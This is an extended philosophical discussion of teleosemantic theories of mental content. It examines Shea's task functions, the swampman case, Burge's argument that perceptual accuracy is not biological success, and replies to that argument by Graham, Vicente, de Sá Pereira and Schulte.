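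On Shea's theory, a correspondence counts as representation only if the animal uses it, because correspondences can be found almost anywhere. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we could rank the calls in the same order. But vervets respond to each call separately and do nothing that depends on the ranking, so on this theory the ranking represents nothing.

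### A robot that finds its charger

Shea shows how the parts fit together with a simple device called a *comparator*, which steers a system by comparing where it is with where it should be. For example, a small robot might move along a line on a workbench. One internal register, *r*, varies with the robot's position, *x*, and another, *t*, holds a target value. The robot computes the difference, δ = *t* − *r*, which controls its wheels so that it moves towards the target and stops when δ reaches zero.

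At first *t* changes at random from time to time, so the robot keeps heading for different places. One day *t* happens to be 10, and at position 10 there is a charger. Charging fixes *t* at that value, and from then on the robot goes to position 10 from wherever it starts, even if someone pushes it off course. Getting to the charger is now a robust outcome that learning has stabilised, so it is a task function. (Shea also describes a simpler version, in which recharging just keeps the robot running. But he limits stabilisation by survival to organisms, so the version with learning fits his definition better.)

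Shea gives no numbers for the robot, but suppose it starts at position 3. If *r* is accurate, it is also 3, so δ is 10 − 3 = 7 and the robot moves towards the charger. Now suppose interference makes *r* read 2 too high throughout the journey.

| Robot's position | δ if *r* is accurate | δ if *r* reads 2 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot stops |
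| 10 | 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot stops | The robot never gets here |

On Shea's theory, *r* represents the robot's position, *t* represents the charger's location, and δ represents how far the robot still has to go, because the correlations between these states and those quantities explain how the robot reached the charger in the past. The accuracy of *r* and δ explains why the robot arrives when it does. If *r* represents the robot as being at position 10 when it is at 8, the error explains why it stops 2 units short.

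Other correlations explain the robot's success less directly. If a lamp stands at one end of the bench, *r* also correlates with the brightness at the robot's position. But brightness helps to explain how the robot finds the charger only because it varies with position. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. We could say that *t* represents the location of a charger or the location of something worth reaching, and nothing that happens to this robot would favor either description.

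Shea thinks we need contents to explain what the robot's different journeys have in common. An engineer could explain every movement by the robot's circuits and wheels, but would miss this common pattern. The robot gets to the same place from different starting points and after different disturbances, and we can explain all these journeys in the same way if we mention what its registers represent. In contrast, we could say that a rifle's firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would add nothing to the explanation that the trigger moves the pin and the pin ignites the cartridge. Shea thinks the same is true of the magnetic bacteria that Dretske discussed, at least as philosophers usually describe them, so on his view they represent nothing.

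Shea admits that mentioning contents adds little when the robot is so simple. Daniel Calder and Jonny Lee, who reviewed his book, also doubt that the usefulness of content shows that representations are real. They would like him to say more about when a successful explanation entitles us to believe in the things it mentions.

### Does psychology explain success?

In *Content without Function*, Robert Rupert (2021) objects that Shea misunderstands what cognitive science tries to explain. In Rupert's view, researchers look for behaviour that differs from what we would expect if there were no effect (the null hypothesis), then model the processes that produce the difference. For example, people who have read a page of text can write answers that correlate with what was on it. A psychologist wants to explain how they do this, and the model doesn't depend on whether anyone regards the answers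 as a success. Similarly, people think hurricanes are bad, but meteorologists don't explain them *as* bad.

Rupert lists many kinds of behaviour for which talk of success seems out of place. Psychologists want to know why one patient develops delusions of grandeur while another comes to believe that he is dead. A person who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to be aware of it becomes more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Rupert doodles on the cover of his notebook. He expects explanations of such behaviour to mention representations, though it is hard to say what would count as success in these cases.

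Shea can't define success as people achieving their own goals, because goals already have content, and content is what he is trying to explain. Rupert objects to using biological needs instead. He sees no plausible route from the need for food and shelter to his doodles, and he doubts that such a route would explain the behaviour of people who are suicidal or who refuse to eat.

Shea replies that Rupert is answering a different question, about what cognitive science sets out to explain. Shea agrees that cognitive science sets out to explain all these cases, but he is asking which behaviours count as successes that accurate representation can explain. He doesn't think cognitive scientists have special authority on that question, and his proposed answer, in many central cases, is task functions. He doesn't use "success" as praise, so the term covers stabbing someone in the heart as well as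 catching a child who falls off a climbing frame.

He also thinks several of the examples fit his theory. People with delusions suffer partly because they misrepresent the world, so misrepresentation helps explain their failure. Priming, as with "stamp" and "lamp", depends on the vehicles of representations rather than their contents.

The reply about priming seems right for "stamp" and "lamp", since the words merely sound alike. It is less convincing when a word like "bread" makes people quicker to recognise "butter", because the meanings seem to matter. The reply about delusions may explain how a false belief makes a patient's life go badly, but it doesn't address the part of Rupert's question about why the patient has one delusion rather than another.

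Shea could answer more generally that a state gets its content from the successes it contributed to and keeps that content when it takes part in something else. A state that represents circles because it once helped someone pick up round objects would then still represent circles when it guides a doodle. Rupert anticipated this answer and doubts that Shea can use it. For Shea, two states are of the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and the processing behind a doodle may be very different from that behind picking up a coin. We probably have to decide case by case whether the difference is too great for the states to be of the same type.

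The objection shows that many explanations in psychology use contents without mentioning success, but not that those contents come from something other than success. Shea could also reply that Rupert's alternative is too broad, because scientists of every kind look for departures from a null hypothesis, and most of them don't need to posit representations.

### The man from the swamp

All the theories discussed so far make content depend on the past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that makes this look like a mistake. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the chemicals there form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, known as *swampman*, walks and talks as Davidson would. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, adds that swampman would arrive thinking he had been sitting in a seminar room a moment earlier, and could give thoughtful answers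 about whether to change careers.

On an etiological theory, swampman's states have no functions, and therefore no content, because he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Yet it seems obvious that he has thoughts about things. Bigelow and Pargetter raised a similar objection about hearts in a world that came into existence five minutes ago. The swampman objection is harder to dismiss, because people who are unsure what a heart is for may still be sure that somebody is thinking.

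Millikan replies that swampman doesn't belong to the kind that psychologists study. When we expect what we learn about one human to be true of another, we are usually right because humans share a common ancestry. Swampman resembles us only by chance. If we correctly guessed what he would do, we would be right by accident, as we would be if we guessed the contents of his stomach from what Davidson had for breakfast. On this view, he isn't human and doesn't have representations, so he can't be a counterexample to a theory about them.

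Shea objects that humans belong to more than one kind. If swampman falls off a cliff, physicists can predict his fall as confidently as Davidson's, because falling depends on what a thing is like now. Millikan needs to explain why content depends on ancestry when falling doesn't. Nearly everyone agrees that ordinary psychological predictions would also be correct for swampman, so content too seems to depend on what he is like now.

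Richmond agrees with Millikan that swampman can't be a straightforward counterexample, but uses him to test whether explanations of behaviour depend on history. Suppose a physics student believes quantum experiments need a conscious observer. His teacher could ask him to imagine a laboratory popping into existence in a universe where nobody is conscious. The usual explanations of the experiments would work just as well there, so they don't depend on consciousness. The teacher doesn't need to claim that such a laboratory could exist. Similarly, we can imagine Davidson without his past and ask whether our explanations of his behaviour lose anything.

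Papineau replies to the swampman case by comparing his theory to a scientific discovery about what our ordinary notion of content picks out. In the actual world, that is something with a history. If swamp creatures were common, we might have used a different notion, but there aren't any. Shea thinks this concedes too much. If a notion without history would explain the behaviour of actual animals equally well, the absence of swamp creatures gives us no reason to prefer the historical one. Papineau still needs to show that leaving out history would make our explanations worse.

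### Two monkeys and a grape

Shea tries to show this with a simpler creature than Davidson's. In the example, lightning produces two macaques. When one sees a grape, it reaches out, takes the grape and eats it. The other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape it sees and closes its hand on nothing.

Shea argues that when the two monkeys first appear, neither is getting it right or wrong yet. Each robustly does what it is disposed to do, and nothing so far makes grasping the grape, rather than the space beside it, what either monkey is supposed to do. If accurate representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, then there is not yet any success or failure for representation to explain.

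After a little while, the monkey that takes grapes has been fed, and getting food has strengthened its habit of reaching as it does. This gives its reaching a task function. If brain damage then makes it reach 15 degrees to the right, it is failing, and we can explain the failure by saying that the monkey misrepresents where the grape is. The monkey that always missed has no such history, because its misses have neither fed it nor taught it to reach that way.

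History matters because it lets us distinguish a fault from a new way of behaving. Suppose damage changes the first monkey's aim before it has ever taken a grape. We could say that it has begun to fail, or that it has begun to succeed at grasping the space to the right. If success is just whatever a creature robustly does, the monkey succeeds both before and after the damage. By the same standard, a newly formed creature that robustly picked and ate poisonous berries would be succeeding until the berries killed it.

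Shea accepts that this argument relies partly on intuition, so he rests his case mainly on the cluster described earlier. In real animals, robust outcomes generally have a history of selection, learning or survival behind them. This history explains why an animal produces those outcomes, while its internal states explain how. A new swamp creature has the internal states but not the history. We can predict what it will do from its physical make-up, but if we treat it as representing things, we are relying on features that are much more widespread in nature and support fewer conclusions.

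On Shea's view, swampman would gain simple contents as soon as he started to learn from his surroundings. Shea compares this to memory and friendship. Swampman would only seem to remember Davidson's colleagues, whom he has never met, but he would soon have real memories of the swamp and could make friends of his own. Shea's theory doesn't cover conscious thought, so he leaves open the possibility that swampman's conscious thoughts have content from the start. Both points make the theory easier to accept, but the second means that Shea hasn't answered the question most people have about swampman, which is whether he is really thinking about his career.

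### Looking forward instead of back

Someone who finds it obvious that the first monkey is doing better might say that grapes are nourishing, so taking one will help the monkey survive, whatever happened in the past. Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity account is forward-looking in this way.

In 2009 Paul Griffiths proposed another forward-looking view, in which functions depend on what will contribute to reproduction. He pointed out that animals often do things that shorten their own lives. Males of several small Australian marsupials put so much effort into a single mating season that they are much more likely to die, and some male spiders mate with females that then eat them. These cases would be a problem for a theory that relied only on survival, but Shea can say that selection stabilised the behaviour because it left the males' ancestors with more offspring. In 2014 Nanay suggested that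 teleosemantics could use effects that *would* contribute to an organism's fitness, which would also avoid the need for a history.

Views like these weaken Shea's argument about the monkeys. He holds that when the monkeys first appear, nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong. But one is about to be fed and the other isn't, a difference that already seems relevant to success. Shea has to explain why it doesn't make one of them right and the other wrong.

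He has two main objections to letting it count. Whether something will help an animal depends heavily on circumstances, and almost anything would help in some circumstances. The monkey that misses the grape might knock over a jar of nuts. Shea mentions Mr Magoo, the short-sighted cartoon character whose blunders keep turning out well by accident. If every effect that could lead to some benefit is a function, there are far too many functions. We could limit the circumstances to the creature's natural habitat, as Bigelow and Pargetter do, but it is hard to say what that is without asking where its ancestors lived. Swampman has no ancestors, so the restriction would be hardest to apply to him. It is also unclear how far ahead we should look, since an effect may increase the number of an animal's children but reduce the number of its grandchildren.

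Shea's other objection is that future benefits don't explain behavior in the way past ones do. The fact that grapes fed a monkey yesterday can help explain why it reaches for one today, but the nourishment it will get from today's grape can't do so directly, because later events don't cause earlier ones. A future benefit can help explain the behavior only indirectly, if things that are likely to help an animal have usually helped it or its ancestors before, and then the explanation depends on history.

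This second objection is strong if functions have to explain why an animal behaves as it does. But a defender of forward-looking functions could say that functions only identify which outcomes are successes, while the animal's current internal states explain how it achieves them. The monkey's brain state would then explain how it gets the grape, and its physical make-up would explain why it has that state. Shea would answer that this leaves out the history that makes representation such a useful notion for real animals. This reply is reasonable, but it appeals to the benefits of his whole approach and doesn't show that the alternative is incoherent. The objection about circumstances seems harder to answer, because a theory of content needs a definite set of functions to start from.

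### The price of each answer

A theory that relied only on evolution would have to deny simple contents to a swamp macaque even after it had spent twenty years finding food and learning from its mistakes. Shea says standard teleosemantics has this consequence. Dretske avoids it because a swamp creature could recruit indicators as well as any other animal. Millikan and Papineau can also avoid it to the extent that they allow learning to create functions directly. None of the three can attribute any content to the creature when it first appears.

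Shea has to accept the odd result that no representation explains why the monkey, on seeing its first grape, takes it and eats it, because the monkey doesn't have any representations yet. A few grapes later, the same kind of process in its brain represents where a grape is. He can say that functions build up gradually and that there may be no sharp line where representation begins. But someone watching only the monkey's brain and hand might see no change between the first grape and the tenth.

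Forward-looking theories can attribute content to the monkey straight away, but they make content depend on likely future benefits. If farmers permanently ploughed up every flower within reach of a hive, the bees' dances would no longer be likely to help the hive. If only likely benefits count, the dances would seem to lose their function just when we most want to say that they are wrong. A theorist can reply that the dances *would* help if the flowers were still there, but must then explain why those circumstances count and others don't.

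One could also drop both history and benefit and rely on robustness alone. Swampman would then pose no problem, but a missile that always lands a kilometre north of its intended target would count as successful.

Shea's position seems the most defensible of these for simple states, mainly because it allows reliable failure without requiring a long evolutionary past. But it still ties content quite closely to success. Suppose a keeper starts giving the other monkey juice every time it closes its hand on the space to the right of a grape. The monkey learns from this, and grasping that space soon becomes one of its task functions. If nothing else the monkey does depends on the brain state that guides its arm, then on Shea's theory that state presumably represents where the monkey should grasp to get juice, and represents it accurately. The monkey is no longer wrong about the grape, although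 its brain and its aim need not have changed much.

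## Burge's argument that accuracy is not biological success

On Shea's theory, rewarding a monkey with juice for missing a grape can turn its error about the grape into an accurate representation of where to grasp. Tyler Burge's theory of perception makes such a change much harder. For Burge, what the monkey sees depends on how its visual system uses light to represent the things the light came from, and rewarding misses need not alter that. He thinks that philosophers who explain accuracy by usefulness have confused two kinds of success, accuracy and biological success. His main argument, in chapter 8 of *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), relies on his account of perception.

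### From light to things

The light that reaches an eye doesn't determine what is in front of it. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, gives the example of a white object in dim light, which can send the eye as much light as a grey object in bright light. Suppose the white object reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and the grey one 20 per cent. The white object then reflects 20 units of light when 25 fall on it, and the grey object reflects 20 when 100 fall on it. Yet people usually see the white object as white and the grey one as grey, presumably because the light from the rest of the scene differs.

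According to Burge, perceptual psychologists try to explain how this is possible by discovering *formation laws*, the regularities by which a perceptual system goes from sensory stimulation to a representation of its distal cause (the thing in the world, rather than the light or the retina). Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, stresses that Burge doesn't treat these transitions as something the perceiver does, even implicitly. The monkey doesn't infer the grape's position from the light, and nothing in its brain has to represent the law. Its visual system changes from one state to another in a regular way, as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them. The same kind of light can therefore lead to an accurate perception on one occasion and an illusion on another, because different things caused it.

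A formation law maps many kinds of stimulation to the same representation. When a person looks at an unevenly lit white wall, different parts of it send different light to her eyes, but she sees it as white all over. Burge calls this a *perceptual constancy*, a capacity to represent a thing or a property as the same despite very different stimulation. He holds that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has constancies. He finds them in vision, touch and hearing but not in smell or taste, so on his view tasting a lemon is not perceiving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he attributes perception to dozens or hundreds of species besides our own, including some arthropods. Ned Block, who shares Burge's general outlook, doubts that genuine perception involves constancies.

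Burge contrasts perception with *sensory registration*. A state registers a condition when it correlates with the condition in a law-like way and the correlation is useful to the organism. Plants register light in this sense, and the magnetic bacteria that Dretske discussed register the earth's magnetic field. Burge thinks the correlation and its biological use explain everything such states do. Calling the bacterium's state accurate when there is little oxygen below would tell us nothing more about the bacterium. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, rejects much of what Burge says about fitness but agrees with him here.

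### A function of its own

Burge holds that a perceptual state has a *representational function*, which is to represent accurately. He thinks this function sets a standard, which he calls a *natural norm* because it applies regardless of anyone's attitude to it. A toad's inaccurate perception falls short of the norm even though toads can't think about norms. According to Coliva, Burge means that perceptions *should* be accurate, in a generic sense of "should". Teleosemantic theorists don't need this claim, since they can treat a function as a purely descriptive standard.

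Burge's interest in this standard is older than the 2010 book. In his 2003 article "Perceptual Entitlement", he tried to explain what warrants people in believing what they see, even if they can't give reasons for trusting their eyes. According to *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, his answer requires a warrant to be a good route to truth. He supported it with the thesis that perceptual states get their contents from relations to the environment. In *Perception*, Burge (2022) again looks to the sciences of perception for the function of perceptual states, and adds a formal semantics that sets out how their contents are structured.

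Burge gives biology a role in determining content because he thinks content depends on the environment. Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, collects passages in which Burge grants that an animal's perceptual capacities depend partly on its practical dealings with things around it, normally in its evolutionary history. To that extent, Burge agrees with Millikan that history matters. Any pattern of light has many possible causes, and Burge thinks that what an animal needs in order to eat, navigate and mate helps determine which of them its perceptions represent.

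Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, finds it puzzling that an animal's way of life could help to make a content what it is. If contents are the outputs of formation laws, then what an animal can represent depends on the laws its perceptual systems follow, and facts about its way of life may only give us hints about what those laws are. Burge suggests that an animal might perceive something as prey or as a danger, but Vicente points out that Burge gives no example of a formation law with that output.

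### The mismatch

Burge claims that there is a "root mismatch" between representational error and biological failure. His argument for this goes roughly as follows.

1. A biological function is a contribution to fitness, and fitness is a practical matter of surviving and reproducing.
2. Accuracy is a match between a state's content and how things are, and such a match has no practical value in itself.
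3. Selection favours a state for its effects, such as the movements it leads to, and being accurate is not one of those effects.
4. So representing accurately is not a biological function of a perceptual state.

A gazelle might have a brain state that occurs when a leopard is near. The state helps the gazelle escape only by making it run. Burge therefore says that the biological function of a "predator detector" is to set off behaviour that avoids predators, and that detecting them is not a function in its own right. He also describes an easily frightened animal that benefits from its false alarms.

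Burge doesn't deny that accurate perceptions usually help animals survive, but he argues that their accuracy as such isn't what helps.

Burge's argument could support several conclusions of greatly differing strength. The weakest is that accuracy is neither fitness nor a contribution to fitness. This is hard to dispute, since accuracy is a relation between a state and the world, while fitness concerns survival and offspring. A stronger conclusion is that representing accurately cannot be a biological function, which would contradict what many vision scientists say about eyes. A further conclusion is that content doesn't reduce to biological function, meaning that we can't explain what makes a state represent something by citing the state's function. Teleosemantics as it stands is compatible with the weakest conclusion, but not with the last.

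### Pumping blood and matching the snow

Graham has his own reason to resist the claim that accuracy cannot be a biological function. He thinks perception justifies beliefs partly because perceptual systems have the function of reliably producing true ones. He cites the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who writes in his textbook *Vision Science* that the evolutionary role of vision is to give an organism accurate information about its surroundings.

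He agrees with Burge that accuracy does not in itself further fitness. But he argues that Burge's conclusion also requires the premise that a capacity is a biological function only if it furthers fitness in itself, and that this premise would leave hardly any functions. Pumping blood, for example, is a mechanical effect that helps an animal only because of how the rest of its body works. A heart that pumped blood round a jar would help no animal. The only functions left would be those that obviously amount to surviving and reproducing, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Hearts would have the function of helping animals flee but not of pumping blood.

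Graham concludes that the premise is false. We find a trait's functions by asking how it contributes to survival and reproduction, given the animal's body and habitat. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the muscles, which lets the animal run from a leopard. Each step is a function of the heart, and none needs to be beneficial by itself. He thinks this is true whether functions depend on past benefits or on likely future ones, so Burge can't avoid the objection by changing his account of function.

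Burge compares accuracy to the whiteness of a polar bear's fur. In the Arctic, the fur matches the snow and hides the bear from seals, so the bear catches more of them. But matching the snow isn't the same as eating, and a bear whose fur matched its surroundings in a zoo would gain nothing from it. Accurate perceptions likewise match an animal's surroundings, and the match helps the animal find food and avoid predators and cliffs. An animal that lost this accuracy but was otherwise unchanged would soon get into trouble.

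Burge says that a state's tendency to produce useful responses is what contributes to fitness. Graham agrees but answers that this explains nothing, because we want to know why the state tends to produce useful responses, and its accuracy is often part of the reason. For example, a gazelle has to run away from a leopard rather than towards it, so running helps only if the state that guides it is right about where the leopard is.

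If accurate perception can explain how a gazelle escapes a leopard, it seems that it could also explain how generations of gazelles escaped, and so why gazelles have the eyes they do. Burge can't object that the leopard's position and the wiring of the gazelle's brain explain the escape without any mention of accuracy. That objection would be a reason to doubt that representation explains anything, and he thinks psychology depends on explanations that mention representation.

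### One process and two functions

Vicente's reading makes the argument harder to answer. On the etiological account, which Burge seems to prefer, a thing's functions are effects that past selection favoured. The gazelle's running is an effect of its brain state, but the state's accuracy isn't, because accuracy depends on what is in the environment when the state occurs. Comparing accuracy to the heart's pumping doesn't help, because pumping is something hearts do.

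The polar bear example may be more useful. Vicente discusses a similar case, the chameleon's skin, and says that selection favoured the skin directly because it matched the background. He thinks perception is different, because selection only favours what a perceptual state makes the body do. The difference isn't easy to see, since matching a branch helps a chameleon only because a bird then fails to notice it, and accuracy helps a monkey only because its hand then lands on the grape. Also, even if accuracy isn't an effect of a perceptual *state*, a visual *system* produces accurate states, and selection can favour the system for doing that. Graham makes his claim about perceptual systems as well as their states.

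Vicente accepts that accuracy isn't an effect that selection favoured, but uses Dretske's theory to argue that it can still be a biological function. Suppose natural selection recruits a brain state that indicates sudden changes nearby, because the state makes the animal flee from them. The state then has the function of causing flight. But it was useful because it caused flight *when something had suddenly changed*, so Vicente holds that the same selection process also gave it the function of indicating sudden changes. He compares it to a temperature sensor built into a thermostat. Once the sensor controls the heating, it has the job of indicating the temperature as well as switching the boiler on and off.

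A state with two functions can perform one and fail at the other. If the animal flees when nothing has changed, its brain state has caused flight, as it should, but has failed to indicate a sudden change. If something does change but the animal's legs are numb, the state indicates the change without causing flight. Burge is therefore right that an error in representing need not be a failure to produce useful behaviour. But the error can still be a biological failure, because both functions come from natural selection.

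This reply conflicts with Wright's formula, which requires a thing's function to be a result of its being there, because a sudden change isn't a result of the state that indicates it. Vicente admits that he has introduced biological functions that aren't selected effects, and that the etiological account may need revision to include them. A theorist who prefers not to revise it can say, with Neander, that the function belongs to the system that produces the state, since the system is what responds to sudden changes by going into that state.

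Vicente also argues that Burge's reasoning would undermine Burge's own account of simpler senses. Burge says that sensory systems have the biological function of carrying information. But carrying information, like being accurate, doesn't in itself help an organism survive. A bacterium that couldn't move would gain nothing from magnets that indicated the direction of the field. If a function has to be practical in itself, then indicating isn't a biological function in bacteria either. Burge could answer that the only biological function of the bacterium's magnets is to steer it, but he would then have to withdraw the claim that its sensory system is *supposed* to carry information.

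Together, these replies seem to defeat the claim that accuracy cannot be a biological function. Graham shows that a function needn't be beneficial in itself, and there are at least two ways to explain how selection, even if it works through effects, could favour accuracy.

### A tiger that misses four times in five

De Sá Pereira goes further and argues that in genuine perception we can't separate accuracy from fitness. He describes a tiger that spots a deer from a distance and creeps towards it. As the tiger moves, the deer's image on its retina grows and the light changes, but the tiger still sees it as the same deer, with the same size and colour. It is using perceptual constancies, so it is perceiving by Burge's own standard. Hardly any hunt would succeed if the tiger were wrong about where the deer was, and a tiger whose eyesight fails with age eventually starves.

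To explain this, de Sá Pereira distinguishes two functions that the senses of complex animals can have. They can indicate the stimulation that reaches the body, as the senses of bacteria do, and they can track the distal causes of that stimulation. Deer may rely on the first function when they bolt at the first sign of danger, before they have seen what it is. The tiger relies on the second, and tracking deer accurately is a biological function for it.

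The example supports the conclusion that accuracy can be a biological function, but not that accuracy and fitness are inseparable. De Sá Pereira mentions that a tiger catches its prey only about once in five attempts, while the small wildcat *Felis nigripes* succeeds in about 60 per cent of its attacks. Some of the tiger's failures must happen even though it saw the deer accurately, for example because it slipped or the deer was faster. Tigers depend on accurate perception over a lifetime, but it may not get them a meal on a particular hunt.

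*Occasional divergence* is success with inaccurate content, or failure with accurate content, on a particular occasion. Examples are the tiger that sees the deer but slips, and the bees that follow a dance to a mown field and happen upon a flowering hedge. *Systematic divergence* is when a whole type of state has been useful throughout its history while being inaccurate all or most of the time.

Every theory that derives content from past success allows success and accuracy to diverge occasionally, as Millikan's does with the bees. Systematic divergence is a much greater threat to these theories, because they cannot derive content without some past accuracy.

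An intermediate case is a state that is usually inaccurate but was accurate on the few occasions that mattered. Millikan can accept this case because she requires only that the accurate occasions explain the benefit. Vicente adds that once selection has given an indicator its function, the indicator could become less and less accurate while the behaviour it causes remains useful. But on Dretske's account, the indicator must have correlated reasonably well with something when selection began to favour it, so it wouldn't have been inaccurate throughout its history.

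The mismatch argument shows that accuracy and fitness are different, but different things can still occur together indefinitely, so it doesn't establish that the two systematically diverge. To use the mismatch against teleosemantics, Burge would need a type of state whose usefulness never depended on its accuracy, and a reason to assign it the inaccurate content rather than content that fits its history better.

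### Whether content reduces to function

Even if vision has the function of producing accurate states, this doesn't by itself support teleosemantics, because a state must already have content to be accurate. A teleosemantic theory has to describe the function without using the notion of accuracy, and then show that having this function gives a state a certain content.

Graham doesn't try to do this, and says he can accept that content doesn't reduce to function. He even offers Burge a new example, a creature whose ancestors gradually stopped moving. It has no predators, feeds like a plant and reproduces without a mate. It still perceives its surroundings accurately, but its perceptions no longer control anything it does. They don't help it survive and didn't help its recent ancestors survive, so they have no biological function. Yet they still seem to be accurate or inaccurate.

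The example is less damaging than it looks. If the creature's distant ancestors used their eyes to find food, a theorist who counts old selection can say that its perceptions still have the contents they acquired then. A theorist who counts only recent selection has to say that the perceptions have lost their contents, or are losing them, which is much less plausible. If no ancestor ever used these perceptions for anything, the creature resembles swampman, and anyone who accepted Millikan's or Shea's response to that case could repeat it here.

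Vicente helps the reductionist more, because we can describe the function of indicating a sudden change without mentioning accuracy or content. On Dretske's theory, a state with this function represents a sudden change. Burge would object that such a state might only register the change. The dispute then depends on whether teleosemantics can explain how registration differs from perception.

Burge also opposes reduction for a reason that doesn't depend on the mismatch. He thinks philosophers want to explain representation in biological terms because they find it mysterious, and that they shouldn't find it so. Psychologists have used the notion in successful explanations since the 1970s, and he thinks there is no better reason to accept a notion than its central place in a successful science. Vicente replies that philosophers can wonder how representation relates to the rest of nature without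 finding it mysterious. Nobody knows how far the sciences fit together, and one way to find out is to test whether the properties one science studies are really those of another.

De Sá Pereira argues that reduction explains a thing without abolishing it, as the discovery that water is H₂O explained water. A biological explanation of representation would likewise leave psychologists free to go on using the notion without analysing it, as physicists use the notion of time. He also notes that psychologists don't all agree that perception involves representation. James Gibson's followers explain perception by an animal's direct interaction with things that offer it opportunities to act.

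Burge's point about psychology shows that representation can be respectable without a reduction, but it gives us no reason to think that a reduction is impossible. To show that it is impossible, he needs either a systematic divergence between accuracy and biological success or an argument that biological functions are the wrong kind of thing to distinguish perception from registration.

### Where perception begins

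Burge's remaining objection is that teleosemantics blurs the distinction between sensing and perceiving. If a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, then a bacterium's magnets and a thermostat both represent something. Dretske was willing to say that simple instruments represent. He thought that a speedometer that registers how fast an axle turns still represents the speed of the car, and that the axle is just part of how it does so. De Sá Pereira finds this unconvincing for organisms like the bacterium, because we have a simpler explanation of what they do.

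The charge applies to some theories of this kind more than others. Shea also denies that the bacteria represent anything, because contents would add nothing to the explanation of how they move. Vicente questions whether Burge's distinction between sensing and perceiving falls outside biology. The difference may be one of degree, or perception may be a distinct kind, but a biological one. Perceptual systems, unlike simpler senses, follow formation laws, but following such laws doesn't prevent a system's states from having biological functions.

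Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, turns this into a positive proposal by combining Burge's ideas about perception with the kind of theory, such as Neander's, that bases a state's content on the functions of the system producing it. He thinks the result draws the distinction Burge wanted, and that Burge's own position may not be coherent. Balthazar describes a 2018 version of the proposal, which also tries to solve the distality problem.

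The version concerns toads, which have nerve cells that fire when something small and long moves past lengthwise, as a worm does. The toad then usually tries to catch it. A strip of cardboard moving like a worm will set the cells off, but food of the wrong shape will not. On Neander's theory, these cells, like the frog's, represent the thing's size, shape and movement. Schulte wants to explain why they don't represent the light instead.

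Schulte answers that the light reaching the toad's eye varies too much for the cells to represent it. An object 1 centimetre high takes up about 2 degrees of the toad's field of view at some distance and 32 degrees very close up, but the cells fire in the same way. Ancestral toads caught worms at many distances, so no single pattern on the retina was present each time. The only thing present each time was a small, long, moving object, so that is what the cells represent. Bacteria lack this constancy of response, so on this theory they represent nothing.

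Dretske had already noticed a loophole in this kind of answer. One could list all the retinal patterns that worms produce and say that *one or another of them* was present every time. Schulte closes the loophole by requiring that a state represent the most natural of the qualifying causes, which rules out a long list of alternatives. Schulte also requires that the state represent the most immediate of these causes, so that the toad's cells don't represent some earlier event that brought the worm there.

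Balthazar raises a small problem and a larger one. The small one is that constancy helps only if ancestors used it. Suppose a species could recognise a colour in any light but evolved where the light never changed. The object's colour and a particular kind of light at the eye would then always have occurred together, and the theory couldn't determine which of them the species' perception represents. He admits that Schulte could modify the theory or accept this consequence.

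The larger problem is about colour vision in ordinary conditions. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of the amount falling on it, the proportion it reflects and the proportion that gets through whatever lies in between. These three values can't be recovered from their product alone. The receptors in the retina lose more information, since two different mixtures of light can affect them in exactly the same way. After examining how visual systems cope with this, Balthazar argues that some stimulation at the eye was present on all the relevant occasions after all, even when the light varied. He also argues, from the chemistry of colour, that Schulte can't fall back on the requirement of naturalness. If he is right, the theory doesn't determine whether a colour experience represents the surface or something nearer the eye.

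This is a serious difficulty for Schulte's account of *what* a perception represents. It is less serious for his reply to Burge, which was about *which* states represent at all. A teleosemantic theorist can still say that constancies separate perceivers from bacteria, even if another condition is needed to explain why we see surfaces and not light.

Burge has to explain that too, and he uses more than formation laws to do it. As Coliva describes his view, an animal's perceptual system can represent a body without being able to tell a body from a pattern of stimulation. The system only has to discriminate between relevant alternatives, and patterns of stimulation are not relevant, partly because they play no role in biological explanations of what the animal needs and does. So although Burge denies that accuracy is a kind of biological success, his theory relies on an animal's needs to settle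 what its perceptions are about.

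## Errors that help an organism succeed

Burge's example is an imaginary rabbit-like animal with an inner alarm for predators. Harmless noises set off the alarm much more often than predators do, so the animal spends much of its time running when no predator is near. But the running keeps it strong and agile, which makes it more likely to escape when a predator does come. According to Burge, each false alarm misrepresents the animal's surroundings but isn't a biological failure, because it still serves the alarm's function of helping the animal avoid predators.

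Graham replies, much as Vicente does, that a state can fail at one function while performing another. The alarm may have two functions, making the animal exercise and representing danger, just as a tongue helps us both eat and talk. When a harmless noise sets off the alarm, the animal gets exercise, but the alarm fails to represent danger accurately.

Graham applies Burge's reasoning to sperm to show that it must be flawed. Suppose an organ that produces sperm gets healthier every time it works, so that over a lifetime it produces more sperm and fertilises more eggs. Burge's reasoning would imply that neither the sperm nor the organ fails at anything biological when the sperm fertilise nothing. Graham finds this absurd, because sperm are for fertilising eggs, whatever else their production does for the organ.

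He also thinks the exercise is a distraction. If the animal would stay in shape anyway, running from a harmless noise does it no good, and the alarm has failed at something. Even in Burge's version, the animal needs its alarm to be right some of the time, because an alarm that put the predator in the wrong place could send a very fit animal towards it.

Graham's reply depends on accurate alarms having helped the animal's ancestors. If the species had never had predators and the alarm had survived only because exercise is healthy, its only function would be to make the animal run, and a teleosemantic theory would give us no reason to think that it represents danger. But Burge's animal does have predators, so this doesn't apply to his example.

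### What the animal is wrong about

Burge and Graham both assume that the animal's alarm state represents danger. Vicente questions this. The state may represent only that there is a sound nearby. It would then be accurate whenever a nearby sound triggers it, and there would be no helpful error to explain.

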